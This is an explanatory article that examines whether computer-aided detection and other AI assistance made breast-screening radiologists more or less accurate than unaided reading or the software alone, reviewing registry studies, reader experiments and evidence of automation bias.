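# Can partial AI assistance make expert review worse than no assistance or full automation?

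## What does it mean for assistance to be worse, and how is that measured?

In assisted review, a machine examines a case and a trained person, who sees the machine's output, makes the final decision. Radiologists work this way when software marks suspicious spots on an X-ray. The alternatives are expert review, in which the person decides without the machine, and full automation, in which the machine's output is the decision and nobody looks at the case. The person in assisted review can accept good suggestions and overrule bad ones, but people do not always tell them apart, so assisted review can be less accurate than one of the alternatives, or conceivably less accurate than both. The longest record on the question comes from screening mammography, the X-ray examination of healthy women for early breast cancer, where clinics adopted computer aids for millions of women before anyone knew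 how the aids affected the radiologists who used them.

### A weak claim and a strong one

"Assistance makes things worse" can mean two things. The weak claim is that an expert assisted by AI performs worse than the better of the expert alone and the AI alone. The strong claim is that the assisted expert performs worse than both, so either removing the AI or fully automating the review would have improved the results.

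A review of the field, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), gives an example in which the machine alone was right 73% of the time, the pair 69% and the human alone 55%. The weak claim holds because the pair did four points worse than the machine alone, but the strong claim fails because the pair did fourteen points better than the human alone. Whether an organisation would gain from the pairing therefore depends on whether it could run the machine alone.

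Averages over many experiments look much the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed each gap in standard deviations, the usual spread of scores within a group. On average, the human-AI pairs beat the humans alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the pairs fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. Part of that shortfall may be an artefact, because chance errors affect which of the two scores higher, so picking the winner after the fact slightly overstates its performance. The experiments also differed enormously, so the averages predict little about any one job. Neither average tests the strong claim, which would require counting the experiments in which the pair did worse than both the human alone and the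 AI alone.

It is hard for an expert and a machine working together to score lower than both the expert alone and the machine alone. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question, the score is the share of right answers, and the pair keeps any answer on which expert and machine agree. Say they disagree on 100 cases and the expert is right on 60 of them. Always following the expert gives 60 right answers, always following the machine gives 40, and tossing a coin gives about 50. To do worse than both, the pair must get fewer than 40 right. The expert would have to pick the wrong answer more often than a coin toss would, or working with the machine would have to cause errors on cases that both would have got right separately, for instance by making the expert careless.

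The "middle" where this trouble might lie also has two senses. It can mean middling ability, where the machine is good enough to influence the expert but not good enough to replace her. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use this sense in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* when they compare the human alone, the assisted human and the AI alone as the AI's ability rises. It can also mean a partial share of the work, where the machine handles some of the cases or steps and people handle the rest. Evidence about one kind of middle is not evidence about the other, because an excellent machine may get only half the cases and a poor one may mark every image. A better machine may fix the trouble if the cause is ability, but may not if the cause is how the work is divided and the machine keeps the same role.

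### How breast screening works

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74 (*Clinician Summary*, 2024). The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (July 2026 version) give their strongest recommendation for ages 50 to 69 and suggest screening that group every two years. They suggest not screening women aged 40 to 44. Britain invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years, which leads to more than two million examinations a year.

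A reader, usually a radiologist, checks the images for clusters of tiny calcium specks, masses and distorted tissue. She then either clears the woman until the next round or recalls her for more tests. Recall usually means further imaging, which settles many cases, and sometimes a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for the laboratory. In a Dutch study of 99,013 screens, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first reader recalled 2,928 women, 1,128 biopsies followed, and 616 women had cancer.

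In that programme a second reader, who could not see the first one's verdict, then recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. Much of Europe accepts that trade-off and uses double reading, settling disagreements by discussion or with a third reader. The European Commission (2019), in its evidence review on double reading, estimated that two readers catch 83% of cancers and one catches 75%. It also found that double reading led to 48 fewer cancers surfacing between rounds and 482 more recalls per 100,000 screens. The accuracy figures rest on three studies, all from when X-rays were still taken on film.

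The United States normally uses one reader, and money is a likely reason. According to Dartmouth's *Radiologists increasingly use computer-aided detection for mammography interpretation*, a summary of research led by Tracy Onega, a second human reading takes radiologists' time, whereas computer-aided detection (CAD), the mark-placing software sold from 1998, brought in extra payment. American readers also recall a larger share of women. Healio's *European breast cancer guidelines recommend screening every 2 to 3 years* (2019) quotes two commentators, Elmore and Lee, who put the American false-positive rate at two to three times that of some European countries. Using one reader probably explains little of this difference, since the Commission's tables show only small effects of double reading on false alarms, and not all in the same direction. Different habits about when to recall are a more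 likely explanation. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, cite a European ceiling of 5% on recalls and found rates of 8 to 12% in American studies.

### The measures, and 10,000 women

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the review catches. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the reader calls back, and the positive predictive value of a recall is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer.

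*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) treats a cancer rate of 0.5% as typical of European programmes that screen every two years. At that rate, 50 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer. A reader with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 90% finds 43 of those cancers and misses 7. She also recalls 995 of the 9,950 women without cancer. Her recall rate is 10.4%, and about 4% of the women she recalls have cancer. Her sensitivity and specificity are close to the American figures for 2007 to 2013, which the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC) reports as 86.9% and 88.9% in *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*.

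If specificity falls three points to 87% and sensitivity stays the same, about 300 more healthy women are recalled and no more cancers are found. If the same change had also caught two of the seven missed cancers, there would have been about 150 needless recalls for each extra cancer found.

The percentage of correct answers is useless here because the reader in the example scores 90%, while someone who cleared all 10,000 women without looking would score 99.5%.

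Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other, so a change in one does not by itself make a reading better or worse. If a machine gives each mammogram a suspicion score, lowering the score at which it recalls a woman catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it (1 for a perfect test, 0.5 for guessing) summarises how well the scores separate cancers from healthy breasts. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system silently at two London services. At one of them it would have recalled 11.3% of women at first and 6.7% after the team reset the threshold. The mix of women also shifted from week to week, but most of the drop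 came from moving the same machine to another point on its curve. An assisted reader can likewise become more willing to recall women without getting better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Assistance has clearly made her worse only if one measure falls and the other does not rise, or rises too little to make up for the fall. Whether it rises enough is partly a judgement about how many false alarms a found cancer justifies.

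Sensitivity also depends on which cancers are counted, so two studies can report very different figures for the same system. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at the screening, the Google system had a sensitivity of 0.913. When they added interval cancers (those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due) and cancers found at the next round three years later, the system's sensitivity was 0.541 and the first human reader's was 0.437.

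Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, used an estimate that about 12% of interval cancers were plainly visible on the earlier mammogram, 26% had left faint signs, and the remaining 62% had shown nothing.

### Where the machine enters the reading

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the reader sees before deciding |
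|---|---|---|
| After the reader's own look | Marks spots for a second look | The bare images first, then the marks |
| During the reading | Displays marks or scores beside the images | Images and marks together |
| Independent second reader | Casts a vote in place of one of two readers | The images only |
| Triage | Sorts women by risk and so sets how much human attention each case gets | Varies: sometimes the score, sometimes only the cases left over |
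| Alone | Recalls or clears | No reader takes part |

Only the arrangements in the first two rows are assisted review in the strict sense. With an independent second reader, the rule for settling disagreements matters a lot. Most of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues gathered sent split votes to another radiologist, but two tested recalling a woman on a single positive vote, human or machine. Triage designs vary even more. Some let the machine clear the lowest-risk women without a human reading, and some also let it recall the highest-risk women outright. The Swedish MASAI trial left every decision to human readers, with two for the top tenth of the risk scale and one for everyone else, and showed them the machine's marks on the riskier cases. Italian medical societies have written guidelines under which AI decides whether a mammogram gets one reader or two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's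 *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. The British GEMINI study used a hybrid design in which two readers worked without seeing the AI's opinion, and a panel of senior readers then looked again at women whom the first readers had cleared but the AI had flagged.

The choice among these arrangements can matter as much as the choice of system. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated one commercial system in three positions on 249,402 mammograms, with thresholds that cut human reading by about half each time. Sensitivity fell by 1.58 points when the system replaced the second reader and rose by 1.33 points when it was used for triage. Replacing the first reader made no detectable difference to accuracy, but sent more cases to arbitration. Similar reductions in human reading can therefore have different effects on accuracy. Because the simulation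 used past human readings, it could not measure how people would have read with the system's assistance.

### Which comparison each claim needs

Comparing the expert's performance with and without assistance shows whether assistance helps her. If she does worse with assistance, the comparison also establishes the weak claim, because she then does worse than the better of the unassisted expert and the machine alone, however well the machine performs. If she does better with assistance, testing the weak claim also requires measuring the machine alone.

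There is no such shortcut for the strong claim, which needs three arms (expert, assisted expert and machine) tested on the same kind of cases, with the same definition of a cancer and the same follow-up. Combining results from separate studies is not enough. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one AI system raised readers' sensitivity from 83 to 86% and their specificity from 77 to 79%, and that the same system alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. The second result comes from different readers and images, so the two results together don't show whether the assisted readers beat the machine.

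The baseline of "the expert alone" also varies by country. One expert reads each mammogram in the United States, but two do in much of Europe, so a single reader who improves with AI may still fall short of the European standard. The European Commission's current guidelines suggest using AI to support double reading and advise against replacing double reading with one AI-supported reader. They rate the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low.

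Ciatto and colleagues came close to a three-arm test more than twenty years ago. Nineteen radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later developed interval cancers, first unaided and then, a week or two later, with CAD printouts. Unaided, they caught 32.2% of the cancers and recalled 16.9% of the healthy women. With CAD, they caught 42.1% and recalled 23.9%. The software alone marked the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases and put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 healthy women. Assisted readers therefore fell between unaided readers and the software on both measures, which supports neither claim. But the software was not designed to make decisions, and if used that way it would have recalled 82% of healthy women. Assisted readers would have had to perform extremely badly to do worse than that, so a serious test of the strong claim had to wait for machines that can read alone.

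The scoring also biased the result in favor of CAD. Ciatto and colleagues assumed that CAD could only add recalls, as its makers intended, so they counted any case that a radiologist had flagged unaided as flagged with CAD too. This meant that sensitivity with CAD could not be lower than without it. In the raw readings of cancers that the software had not marked, radiologists reported suspicion 77 times out of 304 without CAD and 31 times with it.

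## Did computer-aided detection make mammogram reading worse?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of old mammograms, but in 2001 radiologists still used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Around 2015, Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, many private insurers paid more than $20, and Americans spent over $400 million a year on it.

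Computer-aided detection (CAD) looked very useful in early tests. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, cites a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have cut those misses by 77%. But a mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it, and nearly all marks are false. Azavedo and colleagues cite an average of two false marks on each examination, or 400 for every mark on a real cancer. Radiologists find most cancers without help, so marks that reveal a cancer they would have missed are rarer still. On an optimistic estimate, CAD would mark one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss at least 2,000 false marks.

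The FDA told radiologists to read each mammogram before looking at the CAD marks, and not to drop a suspicion because the software had left the spot unmarked. If they all did this, and read as carefully as they would have without CAD, CAD could only add recalls, so it might cause false alarms but could not cause a missed cancer. So if sensitivity really fell when clinics adopted CAD, either radiologists were not following the instructions or they were searching less carefully because they knew the marks were coming.

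### Three studies of ordinary practice

The first large study of CAD in community clinics appeared in 2007. Researchers took records from 43 mammography centres in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado, all part of the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, and linked them to cancer registries to see which women received a breast cancer diagnosis within a year of screening. The records covered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002, and 2,351 cancers. Seven of the centres began using the same CAD product during those years, so the researchers could compare them before and after the change, and with the 36 centres that never used CAD.

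After the seven centres introduced CAD, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. The recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose by 19.7%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. These changes are all unlikely to be due to chance. A return to normal after an unusual period can't alone explain them either, because the seven centres recalled a smaller share of women than the other 36 centres (11.2%) before CAD and a larger share afterwards.

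Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, so the second figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 77.3% to 89.4%, which includes the earlier 80.4%. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The researchers estimated that CAD caused about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found, but this assumes that sensitivity really rose by the measured amount. They estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to measure the effect on sensitivity properly.

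More recalls and perhaps a few more cancers found could mean only that CAD had made radiologists more willing to recall women, so the researchers also compared ROC curves. The area under the curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without (P = 0.005), which suggests that the reading itself got worse. But this comparison used all 43 centres, so most of the unaided readings came from places that never adopted CAD. Radiologists there had more years of experience, and the women had a higher risk of cancer. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure and acknowledged that unmeasured ones might explain the result.

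MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* describes a second, much larger study, published in 2011 and led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. The team analysed more than 1.6 million film mammograms of 684,956 women, taken between 1998 and 2006 at 90 centres in seven states. Twenty-five centres adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months within the study period. After adjusting for differences between the women, the team reported an odds ratio of 0.87 for specificity with CAD. If specificity without CAD were 90%, for example, the odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman would be 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.87 gives odds of 7.8 to 1, or a specificity just under 89%. CAD was therefore still causing extra false alarms, but fewer than in the 2007 study.

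The odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.06, too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. Fenton's team also looked for earlier diagnosis, but CAD did not detectably raise the share of invasive cancers that were at stage I (odds ratio 0.97) or measured 15 millimetres or less (0.92). The team had no record of which mammograms were read with CAD, so it assumed that centres used CAD on all of them once they had bought it. If some centres used it on only some mammograms, the real effects, good or bad, were somewhat larger than the estimates.

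The third study, published in 2015, addressed two common objections to the earlier work: film mammograms had to be scanned before the software could analyse them, and radiologists were still learning to use it. The researchers compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The readers were 271 radiologists at 66 centres. Of the women screened, 3,159 had cancer. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain the lack of benefit.

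This study also found a smaller ROC area with CAD (0.84) than without it (0.88), measured over the range of false-alarm rates that the radiologists actually had. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. However, the statistical model assumed that all radiologists reading under the same condition were equally accurate and differed only in how readily they recalled women. If the better radiologists happened to work without CAD more often, their greater accuracy would have been counted as an effect of reading without CAD.

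The table gives the adjusted odds ratios from the three studies. A figure above 1 favours CAD.

| Study | Mammograms | Correctly clearing a healthy woman | Catching a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2007 | Film, 1998–2002 | 0.68 | 1.46 (interval 0.81 to 2.63) |
| Published 2011 | Film, 1998–2006 | 0.87 | 1.06 (not significant) |
| Published 2015 | Digital, 2003–2009 | 1.02 | 0.81 (interval 0.60 to 1.10) |

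The increase in false alarms shrank from study to study and then disappeared, as did the hint of an increase in cancers found. Radiologists may have acted on too many marks at first and later learned to dismiss nearly all of them, including the useful ones. But the sensitivity figures are too uncertain to establish a trend, and the software and images changed over the same years. The 2007 and 2011 studies drew on the same network and overlapping years, so they are probably not independent.

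### The radiologists who read both ways

The most worrying result in the CAD literature comes from a smaller analysis within the 2015 study, covering the 107 of its 271 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), and their specificity was about the same either way. If CAD caused the difference, it made these radiologists miss about six more cancers in every hundred.

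Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between people who use CAD and people who don't, but the finding depends on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At about 5 cancers per 1,000, that makes some 230 women with cancer, of whom the radiologists missed about 24. If they had done no better than they did with CAD, they would have missed about 38, a difference of roughly 14 cancers. It is also unclear how many radiologists those cases came from, since half of the 271 had not read any mammograms from women with cancer. The upper end of the interval is 0.97, so a handful of cases going the other way would have extended it to include 1, the value that means no effect.

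The mammograms read without CAD may also have been easier. A typical radiologist in this group used CAD on 93% of her cases, and the published figures do not show why she read the rest without it. Some of these radiologists worked at one site with CAD and another without it, with different patients at each. Others may have saved CAD for difficult images. Across the whole study, 73% of the women in the CAD group had had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 58% of the others. That could matter a good deal, because a cancer that has had longer to grow is easier to see. In the 2007 study, radiologists caught 77% of cancers in women whose last mammogram was 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% in women who had waited 21 to 27 months. The 2015 researchers adjusted for time since the last mammogram, age and ethnicity when they compared each radiologist's readings with and without CAD, but they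 could not adjust for every difference between two workplaces.

In the 2015 data, sensitivity was two points lower with CAD overall but six points lower among the 107 radiologists, who read more than half of all the mammograms. The gap must therefore have been smaller or reversed among the remaining radiologists. By a rough calculation from the published totals, those who always used CAD caught at least as large a share of cancers as those who never used it. These were different people at different centres, so this doesn't show that CAD helped them, but it would be unexpected if CAD lowered every reader's sensitivity by six points.

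The researchers advised caution about the result, and their caution seems right. The result is a weak measure of how much harm CAD did, but it is still worth taking seriously because there is separate evidence that radiologists overlook cancers the software has failed to mark.

### Reading the same mammogram before and after the marks

CAD looks better in studies where the radiologist records a decision before seeing the CAD marks and a final decision after seeing them. Each patient serves as her own comparison, so differences between patients at different clinics don't bias the results.

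The best-known example is Freer and Ulissey's 2001 study of nearly 13,000 women. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7% and the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%. The radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and another eight after seeing the marks. That is about 20 extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with 157 in the 2007 study. Most people would probably consider 20 extra recalls worthwhile to find one more cancer.

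In a 2011 talk, Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist then at the University of Chicago, combined seven large studies of this type. AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* reports that he found CAD increased cancers found by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. The share of recalled women who had cancer hardly changed, from 5.0% to 4.9%. The increase in cancers found was not statistically significant, and the article also gives a lower average increase, 5.3%, for studies of this design. Even so, these results are more favourable than those from the consortium's registries.

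This design can overstate the benefit of CAD because the radiologist knows during her first reading that she will get a second look with the marks. Nishikawa acknowledged that she may therefore give the mammogram only a cursory first reading. Suppose that without CAD she would catch 80 of 100 cancers. Expecting help, she searches less carefully and catches 74, and the marks then bring her up to 79. The study would record a gain of five cancers, although she caught one fewer than she would have without CAD. The study measures the effect of showing her the marks at the end, whereas a clinic deciding whether to buy CAD needs to know how she would read without it.

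The opposite bias is also possible. A radiologist who knows that colleagues will see her results may read with unusual care the first time, to avoid the embarrassment of missing a cancer that the software then finds. This leaves fewer missed cancers for CAD to find. Nishikawa thought it was impossible to tell from the published studies which bias, if either, was present.

Ciatto and colleagues avoided part of this problem by holding the unaided and CAD readings in separate sessions, but their scoring ignored detections that radiologists made unaided and missed with CAD. In the published results, the radiologists made 190 correct detections unaided and 248 with CAD, a gain of 58. However, they reported suspicion 46 fewer times with CAD on cancers that the software had not marked. Subtracting that loss leaves a gain of at most 12 detections out of 589 readings, so sensitivity would have risen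 by no more than about two percentage points, instead of ten.

Some of those 46 lost detections may have had nothing to do with CAD, since radiologists often disagree with their own earlier readings of difficult images. Applying the same correction to the healthy women would probably make the increase in false alarms smaller too. Another weakness is that every radiologist read unaided first. The experiment still shows how much a result can depend on the rule that CAD may only add recalls. Researchers can impose that rule when they score the answers, but in a clinic it holds only if the radiologist follows it.

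Other British experiments found no clear effect in either direction. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues tested radiologists and specially trained radiographers with and without prompts. In the first of two experiments, they found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity.

### Could the registry studies have missed a benefit?

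Defenders of CAD argued that the studies of ordinary practice were flawed. Nishikawa mainly argued that a better way of finding cancers does not permanently raise the number found each year. In his simplified example, 100 new cancers become detectable every year, and radiologists miss 20 of them but find those 20 the following year. Each year they therefore find 80 new cancers and 20 old ones, or 100 in total. If CAD then halves the misses, they find 90 new cancers and the 20 left from the year before, so the total rises to 110. The next year only 10 old ones remain, and the total returns to 100. Radiologists using CAD still find ten cancers each year that they would otherwise have found a year later, but comparing yearly totals shows a benefit only in the first year.

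This is a good reason not to read much into the unchanged detection rates in all three registry studies. It does not apply directly to sensitivity, but Levman (2013) described a related problem with measuring sensitivity in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*. The registry studies count a cancer as missed only if it is diagnosed within about a year of a clear mammogram and before the woman's next screening. If the radiologist overlooks a cancer and finds it at the next screening, the first reading still counts as correct.

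Levman's example is a centre that finds 800 cancers a year by screening, while another 200 turn up in women whose mammograms were clear. Its measured sensitivity is 80%. CAD then helps the radiologists find 100 more, which they would otherwise have found at the next round. Measured sensitivity rises to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. But those 100 cancers were already present before CAD, so the true sensitivity then was 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%. CAD therefore raised sensitivity by about nine points, although the measured increase is less than two.

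These arguments explain how a registry study could miss a modest benefit. They do not account for the added false alarms in the 2007 and 2011 studies, which the registries measured well. They also do not easily explain a fall in sensitivity. Levman suggested that the counting problem might help to explain why centres without CAD had higher sensitivity in the 2011 study, but in his example the problem only makes a gain look smaller. A gain would look like a loss only if the groups also differed in some other way, such as in their patients or radiologists.

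Nishikawa proposed a better test, looking at the size and stage of the cancers. CAD's defenders preferred this test because earlier detection should mean smaller tumours. Fenton's team published that comparison in the same summer as Nishikawa's talk and found no shift towards smaller or earlier-stage invasive cancers, though the centres had used CAD for only a little over two years on average and the study could have missed a small shift.

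CAD seemed to increase the detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. After the seven centres in the 2007 study adopted CAD, the share of detected cancers that were DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4%. In the 2015 study, radiologists found 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without. This makes sense, because the software is best at marking calcium specks, a common sign of DCIS. Levman counted the shift as a success, since these cancers have a better outlook. The 2007 researchers were less sure. DCIS can turn into invasive cancer but is much slower to do harm, so finding more of it may save few lives. The benefit of finding these extra cases depends on how many of the women would ever have become ill, and the registry studies didn't follow them long enough to find out.

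### CAD in place of a second reader

In Europe the practical question was usually whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers. The largest trial was CADET II, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). It randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, with 28 of every 30 women receiving both. The reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and the two readers found 199. The recall rate was 3.9% for the reader with CAD and 3.4% for the two readers, a small but statistically significant difference.

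This is the best result in CAD's favour. Two readers generally find more cancers than one, so if one reader with CAD matched them, CAD presumably helped. But the trial didn't measure that help directly, because no group had a single reader without CAD. All the readers had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, so some might have come close to the two-reader result without CAD.

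The sensitivity figures of about 87% are also too high. Azavedo and colleagues report that both methods found the same 170 cancers, so the reader with CAD found 28 that the two readers missed, and the two readers found 29 that she missed. Those numbers add up to the total of 227, which means the total leaves out any cancer that both methods missed. The comparison between the two methods can still be fair, but the figures don't measure what share of all cancers either one caught. The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but some of the cancers were different.

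Nishikawa pointed out that the CADET II researchers also withheld the CAD output in a small fraction of cases, and the readers knew this. They could not count on the marks to catch what they had overlooked, so they had a reason to search properly every time. Radiologists in ordinary American clinics had CAD on nearly every mammogram, without this precaution. This may be one reason CAD did better in the trial than in the registries, although the countries, readers and comparisons also differed.

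A 2012 review by Azavedo and colleagues found only four studies that met its criteria for comparing one reader using CAD with two readers. The reviewers rated the quality of CADET II as moderate and that of the other three as low. Of those three, an American study of 231,221 women found higher sensitivity with CAD (90.4%, compared with 88.0% for double reading) and fewer recalls. A British study of 6,111 examinations found more recalls with CAD and somewhat fewer cancers, though the difference in cancers could have been due to chance. A second American study, of 6,381 examinations, found nearly the same recall rates for both methods. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether CAD could replace a second reader.

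Four years earlier, Taylor and Potts (2008) had favored human readers more firmly in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*. They found better evidence for second readers than for CAD in increasing the number of cancers found. A second reader also reduced recalls if someone settled the disagreements, whereas CAD increased recalls. The longer report of the same work, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, covered ten studies of CAD and seventeen of double reading. Nishikawa rejected its conclusions about CAD because the reviewers had mixed before-and-after readings of the same mammograms with comparisons between different periods. His objection is fair as it applies to the size of the average effect, but recalls also rose with CAD in his own seven studies.

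### How large could the effect have been?

The two kinds of study disagree less than they first appear to, because the benefit CAD could offer in ordinary screening was always small. Ciatto and colleagues estimated that benefit for the programme in Florence, where a single reader caught about 75% of cancers. Most of the cancers the reader missed had left no visible trace on the mammogram, so CAD could not have helped. When they applied the gains from their experiment to the visible cancers, they estimated that CAD would raise the programme's sensitivity by about 0.9 percentage points, even with the generous scoring rule.

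The 2015 study could not have ruled out a gain of that size. Its interval for the odds ratio of catching a cancer, 0.60 to 1.10, corresponds to anything from a loss of nearly seven percentage points of sensitivity to a gain of about one. If part of a gain was hidden in the way Levman described, the true gain could have been somewhat larger. A loss of a few points also fits the data, and the results from radiologists who read both with and without CAD give some reason to suspect one. The most defensible view is that CAD brought no detectable average benefit in American practice and may have caused radiologists to miss some cancers. In its early years it also sent many more healthy women for further tests, at least at the centres in the 2007 study. But when a group of 24 academic radiologists adopted CAD, their recall rate stayed about the same and, according to AuntMinnie, they found only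 1.7% more cancers.

The early false alarms support the weak claim. In the 2007 study, specificity clearly fell and sensitivity did not clearly rise, so the radiologists at those seven centres appear to have done better without CAD. The evidence from later practice is weaker, because specificity was the same with and without CAD and it is uncertain whether sensitivity fell.

This evidence can't establish the strong claim, because none of the registry studies or trials measured how the software would have done as the only reader. In Freer and Ulissey's study, CAD marked 40 of the 49 cancers, almost as many as the radiologists found unaided, but the radiologists dismissed 97.4% of all its marks. Clinics unhappy with CAD could stop using it or pay for a second reader, but they could not have the software read mammograms alone.

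## How do wrong or missing prompts change what a reader decides?

If CAD made some radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have caught, it did so by changing how they searched the image or how they judged what they found. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, including the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks of these tools, describes experiments in which students monitored a simulated flight with an imperfect warning system. When the system failed, they made more errors than students who had no such system, even though the researchers had told them their other instruments were completely reliable.

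A mammogram reader has only the images and the marks, and neither is completely reliable. The marks carry some information, so being influenced by them is not always a mistake.

### Cancers the software leaves unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that R2 ImageChecker, a leading CAD product of the time, marked about 90% of cancers in earlier evaluations and left between 23% and 41% of healthy women's mammograms unmarked in British test sets. If that share is 30%, then among 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer, about 2,985 healthy women and at most 5 women with cancer will have unmarked mammograms. A woman's risk of having cancer is 1 in 200 before the software runs, about 1 in 600 if it marks nothing, and about 1 in 156 if it marks something. An unmarked mammogram is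 therefore good evidence that a woman is healthy, while a mark changes the odds very little. A reader who learns from experience will come to trust unmarked mammograms, which is harmless except for the few women whose cancers the software failed to mark.

Alberdi and colleagues tested how often readers miss those cancers. They assembled 60 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. It had marked nothing in 9 of these cases and only the wrong places in the other 11. Twenty British readers, all of whom had used the software in the earlier experiment by Taylor and colleagues, read the set with the marks and caught 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but this result was so low that they asked 19 other readers to read the same mammograms without CAD. These readers caught 68%.

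| Cancers | Caught with CAD | Caught without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Some of these cancers were probably invisible to anyone. The researchers identified six such cases with the help of six experienced readers. After they removed those cases, the gap for cancers without any mark was still 21 points (33% with CAD and 54% without).

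The second group was added later, so readers were not randomly assigned to the groups. The readers without CAD also did nine points better on the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped the readers with CAD, and they cleared slightly fewer healthy women (86%, compared with 90%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that the readers without CAD were more willing to recall women in general. If that willingness explains the nine-point gap, subtracting it from the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers leaves about 16 points that the missing marks could explain. This correction is crude, but the result is probably closer to the effect of the missing marks than the raw gap is.

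The readers with CAD do not seem to have noticed how poor its output was. Of the 20 readers, ten returned a questionnaire. Four of the ten thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier experiment, although it had missed about twice that share. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. The same could happen in a clinic. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced readers used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

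To avoid comparing unlike groups, Stephen Taplin and colleagues had the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart, according to Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. Of the women, 114 had developed cancer within a year of the mammogram, 113 had developed it in the second year, and 114 had stayed free of it. Overall sensitivity for the first-year cancers was almost the same, 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. But among visible masses that the software left unmarked, the radiologists caught 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it. Among marked masses, they caught 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it.

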